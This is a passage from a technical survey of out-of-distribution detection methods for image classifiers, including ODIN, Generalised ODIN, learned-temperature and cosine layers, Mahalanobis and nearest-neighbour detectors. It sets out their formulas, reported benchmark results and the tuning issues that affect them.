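A large $\varepsilon$ makes detection worse because the expansion holds only close to the original image. In a ReLU network the logits change at a constant rate within one linear region, but a longer step crosses into regions with different rates, so the gradient at the original image predicts the gain poorly. Even if the rates stayed constant, the gradient term would outweigh the mean gap at large $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, an image with a mean gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 500 would score 51, while one with a mean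 gap of 6 and a norm of 400 would score only 46.

### The original results

Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on a DenseNet and a Wide ResNet, which were among the best networks of the time. They trained each on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The OOD images were random noise and photographs from TinyImageNet (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and the scene collections LSUN and iSUN. To fit the photographs into 32 by 32 pixels, they either cropped or shrank them. Shrinking left artefacts that later complicated comparisons.

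The table gives the FPR95 of MSP, followed by that of ODIN.

| Network and training set | TinyImageNet, patches | TinyImageNet, shrunk | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 34.7% → 4.3% | 40.8% → 7.5% | 12.3% → 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 38.9% → 23.4% | 45.6% → 25.5% | 0.3% → 0.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 67.8% → 17.3% | 82.2% → 44.3% | 95.4% → 0.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% → 43.9% | 79.2% → 55.9% | 99.2% → 1.0% |

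The best-known result is for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose FPR95 fell from 34.7% to 4.3% while its AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. The Wide ResNet had a slightly lower error rate on CIFAR-10 than the DenseNet (3.7% compared with 4.8%), but it gained much less from ODIN. Its FPR95 on the patches fell by less than half, and its AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%. How much ODIN helps therefore depends on the network, and the network's accuracy doesn't predict it.

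For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the fall on the patches was larger in percentage points but started from a much worse position. ODIN still accepted 44% to 50% of the shrunken photographs. These are also statistically closer to CIFAR-100, at 0.09 to 0.12 on the distance measure that Liang and colleagues used, compared with 0.41 to 0.43 for the patches.

The gains were much smaller when the unfamiliar images closely resembled the training set. When the DenseNet was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2% and AUROC rose by less than one point. When the datasets were swapped, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%, and splitting CIFAR-100 into 80 known and 20 unknown classes gave similarly little improvement.

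Noise was the easiest case. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best temperature against noise was 1, so the perturbation caused the whole fall from 95.4% to 0.2%.

ODIN's score can also help detect misclassified images. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that ODIN accepted 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images. The DenseNet labelled 98.5% of the accepted images correctly but only about 82% of the rejected ones. By these figures, the lowest-scoring fifth of the images contained about three quarters of the network's mistakes.

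### Tuning on the test datasets

The results above depend on how Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$. For each OOD dataset, they set aside 1,000 images, on which they tried ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested the detector on the remaining images.

The tuning used no test images, but the images it did use came from the same collection as the test images. For example, the detector was tested on shrunken LSUN scenes with settings that had worked well on other shrunken LSUN scenes. People who deploy a detector rarely have a thousand examples of the unfamiliar inputs it will meet. The comparison with MSP was also uneven, because MSP has no settings to tune.

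Liang and colleagues anticipated the objection and took settings tuned on one OOD dataset and tested them on the others. They concluded that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". The evidence is fairly good for the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where settings tuned only on Gaussian noise still gave an FPR95 of 4.3% on the TinyImageNet patches.

The exceptions involve LSUN patches, for which the best $\varepsilon$ was 0 instead of 0.0014. Settings tuned on them raised the FPR95 on shrunken TinyImageNet pictures from 7.5% to 14.9%, still far better than MSP's 40.7%. However, Liang and colleagues ran this check only on networks trained on CIFAR-10. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best $\varepsilon$ varied more, from 0.0018 to 0.0038.

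The settings proved more fragile in later tests. Tajwar and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and another on a tenth of it, and used both to detect photographs of house numbers. The best $\varepsilon$ for either network gave very poor results with the other. They report that a badly chosen $\varepsilon$ can make ODIN perform worse than MSP, and they know of no principled way to choose $\varepsilon$ without OOD images.

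Huang and colleagues report such a loss for a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with $T$ fixed at 1000 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.004. Compared with MSP, ODIN cut FPR95 on LSUN patches from 66% to 26% but raised it on house numbers from 86% to 95%.

When Tajwar and colleagues chose ODIN's settings without using OOD images, they set $\varepsilon$ to 0 and $T$ to 1000. ODIN then had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 dataset pairs. Temperature scaling alone, with one fixed value, therefore usually improved on MSP, though this count doesn't show by how much.

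Researchers have since handled the tuning in different ways. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017), an early paper to reuse ODIN, used a validation set to choose both settings from short lists of values. *OpenOOD* allows at most five values for any detector's setting and chooses among them using a separate set of OOD images. Hsu and colleagues removed the need for OOD images in Generalised ODIN. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) still ran ODIN over a grid of temperatures and perturbations.

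### The perturbation on ImageNet

When Huang and colleagues applied ODIN to networks trained on ImageNet-1K, they found that the perturbation brought no further gain, so they set $\varepsilon$ to 0 and used only temperature scaling, with $T = 1000$. On a 101-layer ResNet, this lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets from 77.0% to 73.0% and raised the average AUROC from 79.3% to 82.6%. The improvement was larger on a DenseNet, where the average FPR95 fell from 64.5% to 53.2%. Salehi and colleagues also judge that temperature scaling generally contributes more than the perturbation.

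*Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) tested ODIN on several networks, with images of classes outside ImageNet-1K as the OOD set. The highest AUROC, 82.2%, came from a ResNet-152 with $\varepsilon = 0.0024$, but the lowest FPR95, 76.9%, came from a ResNeXt-101 with no perturbation. Because these results come from different networks, they don't isolate the effect of $\varepsilon$. They give little reason to run the extra backward and forward passes that perturbation requires for every image.

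## Generalised ODIN: a learned divisor and no tuning on unfamiliar data

ODIN needs a temperature and a step size, and Liang and colleagues chose both using images from the OOD collections they then tested it on. Hsu and colleagues designed Generalised ODIN to keep ODIN's two ideas without tuning on OOD images. The network learns a divisor during ordinary training, which replaces the fixed temperature, and the step size is chosen using only familiar images. However, Generalised ODIN is not a post-hoc detector, because it requires replacing the classifier's last layer and training the network again.

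A simpler way to avoid tuning is to keep ODIN's published values, as *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) does with $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$. These values may not suit a new network, though, since Tajwar and colleagues found that the best $\varepsilon$ for one network could be very poor for another.

### The decomposed confidence

A classifier that has seen only familiar images estimates the probability of a class on the assumption that the image is ID. Hsu and colleagues make this assumption explicit. With "in" standing for the event that the image is ID, the rule for conditional probability gives

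$$p(y \mid \text{in}, x) = \frac{p(y, \text{in} \mid x)}{p(\text{in} \mid x)}.$$

The numerator is the probability that the image is familiar and belongs to class $y$, and the denominator is the probability that it is familiar. In the paper's example, an unfamiliar image has a joint probability of 0.09 for its best class and a probability of 0.1 of being familiar. Both numbers are low, as they should be, but the classifier outputs 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. For the dog-and-cat classifier, this would be a fox with a 10% chance of being a dog or a cat and, if it is one of the two, a 90% chance of being a dog.

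Either the numerator or the denominator would be a better detection score than the whole fraction. Hsu and colleagues prefer the numerator, the joint probability, because its largest value can be used both to choose a class and to decide whether to accept the image. A network could learn the joint probability directly if labelled OOD images were available. Hsu and colleagues concede that without such images there is no principled way to learn either part, so they build the fraction into the network's structure and rely on training to separate the two parts.

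### The new last layer

Each logit becomes a quotient,

$$f_i(x) = \frac{h_i(x)}{g(x)}, \qquad g(x) = \sigma\big(\mathrm{BN}(w_g^\top \phi(x) + b_g)\big).$$

A linear layer turns the penultimate features into a single number, which batch normalisation (BN) rescales by its usual mean and spread. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ then maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, which is $g$. All classes share $g$, but each has its own $h_i$. Hsu and colleagues tried three formulas for $h_i$.

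| Variant | $h_i(x)$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | $w_i^\top \phi(x) + b_i$ | the ordinary logit |
| Distance | $-\lVert \phi(x) - w_i \rVert^2$ | closeness to a learned centre for the class |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{w_i^\top \phi(x)}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert \phi(x) \rVert}$ | the angle to the class's weights, whatever the length of the features |

Training uses the standard loss on familiar images, with softmax applied to the quotients $f_i$. If $g$ is fixed at 1, the inner-product variant is an ordinary classifier.

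The divisor $g$ takes the place of ODIN's temperature in the formula, but it varies from image to image, and the network learns it during training. Because $g$ is below 1, it sharpens the probabilities, whereas ODIN's $T = 1000$ flattens them. Like any temperature, it can't change the predicted class.

After training, the detector drops the divisor and scores each input with $s(x) = \max_i h_i(x)$. Suppose a clear picture of a dog has cosines of 0.8 for "dog" and 0.2 for "cat", with $g = 0.1$, and a picture of a fox has cosines of 0.4 and 0.1, with $g = 0.05$. Both pictures get logits of 8 and 2, so MSP is 99.8% for each, but their new scores are 0.8 and 0.4. Hsu and colleagues also tested $g$ alone as a score, because it takes the place of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$ in the fraction.

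### Choosing the step size from familiar images

Generalised ODIN turns an image $x$ into a perturbed image $\hat{x}$ as ODIN does, except that the gradient can come from any detection score $S$. The step size is the one that gives held-out familiar images the highest total score,

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_{\varepsilon} \sum_{x \in D_{\text{in}}^{\text{val}}} S(\hat{x}),$$

out of six candidates: 0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08. The search needs neither OOD images nor class labels. Because the grid is coarse, the best candidate may overshoot, and Hsu and colleagues suggest halving it in that case.

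Generalised ODIN selects the perturbation step that raises the scores of familiar images most. The rationale is that familiar images usually gain more from the perturbation than unfamiliar ones, as Liang and colleagues observed, so this step should also separate the two groups. But the criterion ignores how much unfamiliar images gain, so it could select a step that raises both groups' scores equally. The grid of candidate steps also omits zero, so the method always perturbs the image, even when leaving it unchanged would work better.

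Hsu and colleagues used no OOD images to choose $\varepsilon$, but they computed the final results on the same familiar images that they had used to choose it. Zhang and colleagues are therefore partly right to list Generalised ODIN among the methods whose settings came from test samples. Choosing $\varepsilon$ from six values leaves little room for overfitting. The choice of variant matters more, because Hsu and colleagues made the cosine variant their main method after it proved the most robust in tests on OOD images.

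### Results with and without tuning

The main experiment tested a 100-layer DenseNet, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, on eight OOD datasets over three training runs. Six of the datasets were ODIN's patches and shrunken photographs from TinyImageNet, LSUN and iSUN, and images of house numbers. The other two were random noise. The comparison included the Mahalanobis detector, which scores an image by how far its features are from the average features of each class.

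The table gives AUROC for three of the datasets. "Tuned" means the settings were chosen using images from the same OOD dataset the detector was tested on. Hsu and colleagues took the tuned figures from the paper that introduced the Mahalanobis detector. The untuned version of ODIN uses $T = 1000$ and an $\varepsilon$ chosen on familiar images. The cosine variant's $\varepsilon$ is chosen the same way.

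| Training set and OOD images | MSP | ODIN, tuned | ODIN, untuned | Mahalanobis, tuned | Mahalanobis, untuned | Cosine variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet (shrunk) | 91.5 | 98.5 | 90.1 | 98.8 | 98.2 | 99.1 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN (shrunk) | 93.9 | 99.2 | 92.9 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 88.1 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 98.1 | 98.0 | 98.8 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (shrunk) | 76.4 | 85.2 | 91.1 | 97.4 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
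| CIFAR-100, LSUN (shrunk) | 78.2 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 98.0 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 78.1 | 93.8 | 85.6 | 97.2 | 89.9 | 95.9 |

The cosine variant has the highest AUROC in every row but the last, even against detectors tuned on the right kind of OOD image. On CIFAR-100 against shrunken TinyImageNet, its FPR95 was 6.7%, compared with 77.7% for MSP, 40.6% for untuned ODIN and 18.0% for untuned Mahalanobis.

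On CIFAR-10, untuned ODIN did worse than the MSP baseline on most of the eight datasets, although Hsu and colleagues' summary describes it as significantly better. Its AUROC was lower than MSP's on five datasets with the DenseNet and on six with a ResNet-34. With the ResNet-34, its AUROC on house numbers was 63.9%, compared with 87.7% for MSP. Untuned ODIN combines a fixed temperature with an automatically chosen step, and these figures don't show which of the two lowered the AUROC.

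On CIFAR-100, however, untuned ODIN beat tuned ODIN on both sets of shrunken photographs. This could be because the tuned figures came from another team's networks, or because the new grid includes steps much larger than 0.004, the largest in the original search. The MSP figures for shrunken TinyImageNet had a standard deviation of about three points across Hsu and colleagues' three runs, so differences of a few points between teams mean little.

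### Which parts do the work

Hsu and colleagues also tested the parts separately on a ResNet-34, without perturbation. The table averages their AUROC figures over the eight OOD datasets. The "$g = 1$" columns are for a network with no learned divisor, and the "$h$" and "$g$" columns show the two possible scores from a network that had one.

| Variant | CIFAR-10, $g = 1$ | CIFAR-10, $h$ | CIFAR-10, $g$ | CIFAR-100, $g = 1$ | CIFAR-100, $h$ | CIFAR-100, $g$ |
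|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 89.3 | 97.0 | 97.3 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 56.6 |
| Distance | 91.7 | 98.1 | 95.4 | 76.8 | 95.1 | 46.6 |
| Cosine | 75.4 | 97.9 | 87.7 | 57.0 | 94.2 | 59.3 |

On CIFAR-10 all three variants worked, and even $g$ alone was a good score in the inner-product and distance variants. On CIFAR-100 the inner-product variant was no better than an ordinary classifier, and $g$ was close to chance. The inner-product variant did worst on noise. With the DenseNet and perturbation, its AUROC against Gaussian noise was 6.8%, which means it ranked a noise image as more familiar than a CIFAR-100 picture about 93% of the time.

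One likely reason is that the loss depends only on the quotient $h_i/g$. If the network doubles both $h_i$ and $g$ for an image, the logits and the loss stay the same, so training doesn't fix the level of $h_i$, which is the detection score. An inner product can grow just because the features get longer. The cosine and distance variants have less freedom, because a cosine doesn't depend on feature length and a distance has a fixed zero point at the class centre.

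Hsu and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting. They tested this with dropout, randomly switching off 70% of the features during training. On CIFAR-100, dropout raised the inner-product variant from 72.3% to 85.1% and $g$ from near chance to between 72% and 83%, so overfitting seems to explain part of the failure. But dropout made the two better variants worse, lowering the distance variant from 95.1% to 88.3% and the cosine variant from 94.2% to 84.8%, perhaps because missing features distort distances and angles.

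The new layer also lowers classification accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.8% with the cosine variant. Adding dropout limited the decrease to one point but worsened the detection performance just described. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by at most 0.3 points.

Most of the improvement in detection comes from the new cosine layer. For the ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100, AUROC against shrunken TinyImageNet was 75.1% with MSP, 91.8% with the cosine layer, and 95.9% with both the cosine layer and perturbation.

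### A fixed divisor can do almost as well

The ablation makes the learned divisor look more important to the cosine variant than it probably is. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so with $g = 1$ and 100 classes, softmax can give the correct class a probability of at most 6.9%. Such a network can't fit its training labels well, however good its features are. A fairer comparison would use a fixed divisor small enough to allow confident predictions.

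Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani (2019) had made that comparison in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*. They independently developed almost the same cosine layer, multiplying the cosines by a predicted scale $s$ that corresponds to $1/g$. They used a Wide ResNet, with shrunken TinyImageNet images as the OOD set.

| Scale | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
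|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 16 | 94.1 | 82.8 |
| Fixed at 32 | 96.5 | 89.0 |
| Fixed at 64 | 87.1 | 95.7 |
| Fixed at 128 | 62.0 | 94.8 |
| Predicted for each image | 95.2 | 91.3 |
| Predicted, no weight decay on the last layer | 97.7 | 95.8 |

Under the same training conditions, the best fixed scale beat the predicted one on both datasets. The predicted scale did better only after Techapanurak and colleagues also stopped applying weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to the last layer. They didn't report results for fixed scales without weight decay. The predicted scale is clearly more convenient, because the best fixed scale differs between datasets and finding it would again require OOD images.

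They also found that the TinyImageNet and LSUN patches many papers had taken from ODIN's code repository have a black frame two pixels wide, which makes them easier to detect. For the Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, using TinyImageNet patches without the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC from 91.7% to 87.1%, but the cosine method's only from 96.8% to 95.9%, so the frame doesn't explain the cosine method's lead. The cosine method uses no perturbation and took 0.22 seconds for a batch of 128 images, compared with 0.61 for ODIN. They left open why it works so well.

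### Whether the divisor measures familiarity

Hsu and colleagues suggest that $h_i$ comes to behave like $p(y, \text{in} \mid x)$ and $g$ like $p(\text{in} \mid x)$. They admit that the structure encourages this but doesn't guarantee it.

The functions $h_i$ and $g$ can't literally be these probabilities. If they were, the quotient $h_i/g$ would already be $p(y \mid \text{in}, x)$, a number between 0 and 1. The network applies softmax to these quotients, and softmax over ten numbers between 0 and 1 can't give any class more than about 23%. The network could therefore fit its training labels only by moving $h_i$ and $g$ away from the probabilities. But a detector only needs to rank inputs correctly, so it would be enough for $h_i$ and $g$ to rise and fall with the probabilities.

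The argument for this is that an image far from the bulk of the training data tends to have small values of $h_i$, and the network can still reduce the loss by making $g$ small, which enlarges the logits. A typical image already has a large $h_i$, so there is less reason to shrink its $g$. A small $g$ would then indicate an unusual image.

The derivative of the loss shows when this holds. For an image with correct class $y$ and predicted probabilities $p_i$,

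$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{1}{g^2}\Big(h_y - \sum_i p_i h_i\Big).$$

If the correct class has the largest $h$, the derivative is positive and training lowers $g$. If $h_y$ is below the weighted average, as it is for a confident mistake, training raises $g$. For example, suppose the cosines are 0.6 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", and $g = 0.1$. If the picture shows a cat, halving $g$ reduces the loss from 0.31 to 0.13. If it shows a dog, halving $g$ increases the loss from 1.31 to 2.13, and doubling $g$ reduces it to 0.97. Classifiers often get unusual images wrong, and training then raises $g$ for those images, contrary to the proposed interpretation.

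*Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2024) introduces AbeT, a detector based on this opposite effect. AbeT uses the same cosine layer but keeps the divisor in the score, which is $\log \sum_i \exp(h_i(x)/g(x))$. If $g$ were small for unfamiliar images, dividing by it would raise their scores and make detection worse, but AbeT outperformed Generalised ODIN. On CIFAR-100 with a small ResNet-20, its average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 94.0%, compared with 90.7% for Generalised ODIN. On ImageNet-1K the figures were 91.8% and 83.9%. Adding ODIN's perturbation made AbeT slightly worse.

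LeVine and colleagues explain that the divisor is higher for images the network misclassifies, and that unfamiliar images resemble these. For each photograph in a set of OOD scenes, they found the CIFAR-10 test image with the closest features. The network labelled 76% of these neighbours correctly, compared with 92% of all the test images.

They also report a case in which the method fails. With handwritten digits as the training set and textures as the OOD set, AUROC was 95.5% when training accuracy was 88%. Five epochs later, training accuracy was 98% and AUROC was 7.9%. Once mistakes are rare, almost every update lowers the divisor $g$, which may end up smaller for textures than for digits, and that would reverse the ranking. Frequent mistakes don't guarantee good detection, though, since AUROC was only 37% after the first epoch, when the network misclassified about half the training images.

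This could reconcile AbeT with Hsu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, in which $g$ was larger for familiar images. A ResNet-34 makes few mistakes on the CIFAR-10 training images, and a ResNet-20 trained on heavily altered images probably makes more. This explanation doesn't account for why $g$ was close to chance for the ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. Still, whether $g$ is larger for familiar or unfamiliar images seems to depend on the network and on how far training has gone, which would not happen if $g$ were a true estimate of $p(\text{in} \mid x)$.

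### Later versions of the divisor

The whole original team, joined by Junjiao Tian, returned to the idea a year later. Tian, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data*, added a second learned quantity $\beta(x)$ to the length of the feature vector before dividing, which gives the logits

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert + \beta(x)}{g(x)}\, \lVert w_i \rVert \cos\theta_i,$$

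where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the features and the weights of class $i$. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the inner-product variant of Generalised ODIN without its bias term. Tian and colleagues say plainly that $g$ and $\beta$ cause overconfidence, because training fits them to push the correct class's probability towards 1. They refit both on held-out familiar images to calibrate the probabilities. Detection stays the same, because their score uses only the features and the class weights.

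Other researchers replaced the learned divisor with a formula. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) notes that once a network classifies a training image correctly, it can keep lowering the loss just by making its logits larger. The paper's method, LogitNorm, prevents this during training by dividing the logit vector by the product of its length and a constant. *Classifier-head Informed Feature Masking and Prototype-based Logit Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applies the idea to an already trained network, multiplying each class's logit by the cosine between the image's features and the average features of that class.

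In *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that LogitNorm squeezes the features into a few directions and lowers accuracy. They instead divide the logits by the average distance of the features from the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. This divisor has no constant to tune, and after 200 epochs of training it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 by at most 0.1 points.

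The learned divisor mostly improves far-OOD detection. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and scored with MSP, it raised AUROC on far-OOD data from 77.8% to 84.5% but lowered it on near-OOD data from 80.3% to 79.7%. On ImageNet-1K, far-OOD AUROC rose from 85.2% to 93.2%, while near-OOD AUROC rose only from 76.0% to 76.9%. On CIFAR-10, however, near-OOD AUROC rose by almost five points.

Generalised ODIN shows the same pattern, but its original CIFAR experiments could not reveal it because none of the eight OOD datasets closely resembled the training set. Tian and colleagues trained the cosine variant on CIFAR-100 and tested it without perturbation. With house numbers as the OOD set, its AUROC was 95.4%, compared with 77.4% for MSP on an ordinary network. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, its AUROC was 76.9%, below the 80.7% that MSP reached. When CIFAR-10 was the training set and CIFAR-100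 the OOD set, however, the cosine variant scored higher than MSP, 92.3% to 88.9%.

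## Detectors that use internal features, outlier data or pretrained models

Generalised ODIN changes the classifier's last layer, but its score still depends on how an image's features compare with the learned class weights. Other detectors use more information. Some compare the image's full feature vector with those of the training images. Others use a classifier that was also trained on outliers, or a model pretrained on captioned images that cover far more than the known classes.

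### Distance from the class averages

The standard feature detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from an average relative to how much the data normally varies in that direction. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average penultimate features $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

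$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i), \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(\phi(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top,$$

where $N_c$ is the number of training images in class $c$ and $N$ the number in all classes. The score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class average:

$$s_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c D_c(x), \qquad D_c(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

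The method needs labelled training images but no retraining.

Lee and colleagues justify it by a link with softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. Expanding the distance gives

$$D_c(x) = \phi(x)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) - 2\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

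The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax but remains in the distance, where it gives the detector extra information. However, a softmax classifier can be accurate on features that are far from Gaussian, so its accuracy doesn't show that the Gaussian assumption holds.

Suppose the dog-and-cat classifier has two features. Dogs average $(2, 0)$ and cats average $(-2, 0)$. Within each class, the first feature has variance 1, the second has variance 0.04, and the two are uncorrelated. The distance to the dog average is then $(\phi_1 - 2)^2/1 + \phi_2^2/0.04$.

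| Image | Features | Ordinary squared distance | Mahalanobis distance | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly dog-like | (3.5, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 | over 99.99% |
| Odd second feature | (2, 1) | 1 | 25 | 99.97% |
| Halfway between dog and cat | (0, 0) | 4 | 4 | 50% |

The image with the odd second feature is the most familiar of the three by ordinary distance. But its deviation of 1 is five standard deviations, so it is by far the least familiar by Mahalanobis distance. MSP doesn't flag it, because the second feature doesn't help to tell dogs from cats.

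The plain distance did worse than ODIN. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as the OOD set, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 68% for MSP, 45% for the plain distance and 13% for ODIN. Adding an ODIN-style perturbation, which moves the image towards the nearest class average, reduced the distance method's FPR95 to 8%. Combining the distances from several layers, without perturbation, reduced it to 9%, and doing both reduced it to 4%.

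Combining the layers requires a weight for each one, and Lee and colleagues fitted these weights on images from the OOD set under test. They also tried fitting them on adversarial images, which requires no OOD data. They report that this version still outperformed ODIN tuned on OOD images, but it didn't in every case. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, switching to adversarial images raised FPR95 on house numbers from 8% to 58%, compared with 37% for tuned ODIN.

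### Subtracting a background distance

The squared Mahalanobis distance adds up squared deviations in every direction, including directions that don't help to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. With 512 Gaussian features, a familiar image's squared distance from its class average has a mean of about 512 and a standard deviation of about 32. A shift of five standard deviations in one direction adds only about 25 to an unfamiliar image's squared distance, which is less than the normal variation between familiar images.

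Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10. The two datasets differed clearly in the 120 directions with the largest variance and hardly at all in the rest, which still contributed much of the total. Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_c^{\text{rel}}(x) = D_c(x) - D_0(x),$$

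where $D_0$ is the distance under a single Gaussian fitted to all training images, whatever their class. The score is again the negative of the smallest value over the classes.

In the two-feature example, with equal numbers of dogs and cats, the background average is $(0,0)$. The first feature's background variance is 5, of which 1 comes from variation within the classes and 4 from the gap between them. The second feature's variance stays at 0.04.

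| Image | Distance to dogs | Background distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly dog-like | 2.25 | 2.45 | −0.20 |
| Odd second feature | 25 | 25.8 | −0.80 |
| Halfway between dog and cat | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The 25 from the second feature appears in both distances and cancels, so the halfway image is now the least familiar and the odd one the most familiar.

In general, the background covariance equals $\Sigma$ plus the spread of the class averages. Once the features are rescaled to have unit variance within each class, the subtraction therefore cancels every direction in which the class averages coincide, leaving at most $K-1$ directions for $K$ classes. This helps if the cancelled directions contain only noise, but it also removes any signal that makes an unfamiliar image stand out in them.

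The relative distance outperforms the plain one in some near-OOD tests. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 74.9% for the plain distance, 81.0% for the relative one and 80.1% for MSP. On DNA sequences from unknown bacteria, the corresponding figures were 53.1%, 69.0% and 66.5%. The relative distance brought no improvement for a vision transformer (ViT) pretrained at large scale and then trained on CIFAR-100, where the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative one 93.1%. Ren and colleagues suggest that such training leaves few useless directions to remove.

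The subtraction can make detection worse in other settings. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) reports that on an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, the average FPR95 was 49.5% for the plain distance and 62.5% for the relative one.

Other methods correct the plain Mahalanobis distance without discarding whole directions. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) adjusts the covariance matrix and raises the average near-OOD AUROC of a ResNet-18 from 68.8% to 79.8%. Mahalanobis++, a variant now commonly used for comparison, scales all feature vectors to the same length before fitting the averages and the covariance. Yang, Kim and Bahk tested it on five networks and found that it raised the average AUROC from 74.5% to 83.6%, and that of a ResNet-50 from 63.6% to 82.5%. Guglielmo and Masana, using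 other ResNet-50 weights and a different mix of OOD data, found that it slightly worsened FPR95, from 49.5% to 52.0%. How the network was trained seems to matter as much as the correction.

### Distance to the nearest training images

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption, which a statistical test had rejected for the features of every class they examined. Their detector stores the features of all training images, scaled to length 1, as $z_i = \phi(x_i)/\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert$. It scales a new image's features in the same way and finds the distance $r_k(x)$ to the $k$-th nearest stored vector. The score is

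$$s_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -r_k(x),$$

with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100. Using the fiftieth neighbour instead of the first prevents one stray training picture from making an unfamiliar image look familiar. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so the method ranks images by angle and ignores the length of the features.

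With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over five OOD sets was 94.6% for nearest neighbours, 93.1% for the energy score and 86.5% for the Mahalanobis distance. Results for the Mahalanobis distance varied widely between sets. It did better than nearest neighbours on house numbers (97.8% against 95.5%) but much worse on photographs of places (69.6% against 89.9%).

Most of the gap between the two distances disappeared when Sun and colleagues trained the network with a contrastive loss, which draws images of the same class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. Nearest neighbours then averaged 97.9% and the Mahalanobis distance 97.2%. Better features evidently improved detection more than a better distance measure did. CIFAR-100 images were still hard to reject, with an FPR95 of 39% for nearest neighbours, compared with an average of 11% on the five easier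 sets.

The method also needs a lot of memory, about 10 gigabytes to store the features for ImageNet-1K and a ResNet-50. Keeping the features of only a sample of the training images can make detection much worse. With an ImageNet-trained vision transformer, Yang, Kim and Bahk measured an AUROC of 77.8% using all the training images, 37.0% using a tenth of them and 44.8% using a hundredth. They attribute the drop to hubness, the tendency in high-dimensional spaces for a few points to be the nearest neighbours of many others. A value of $k$ that suits the full training set may also be too large for the smallest sample, which has about 13 images per class, because most of the neighbours must then come from other classes.

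### Leftover features as an extra logit

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits in one score. It first finds the main directions in which the training features vary, and then measures the part of a new image's features that lies outside them, $\phi^{\perp}(x)$. The length of this residual, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$ that depends only on familiar images, becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class meaning "none of these". The softmax probability of that class is

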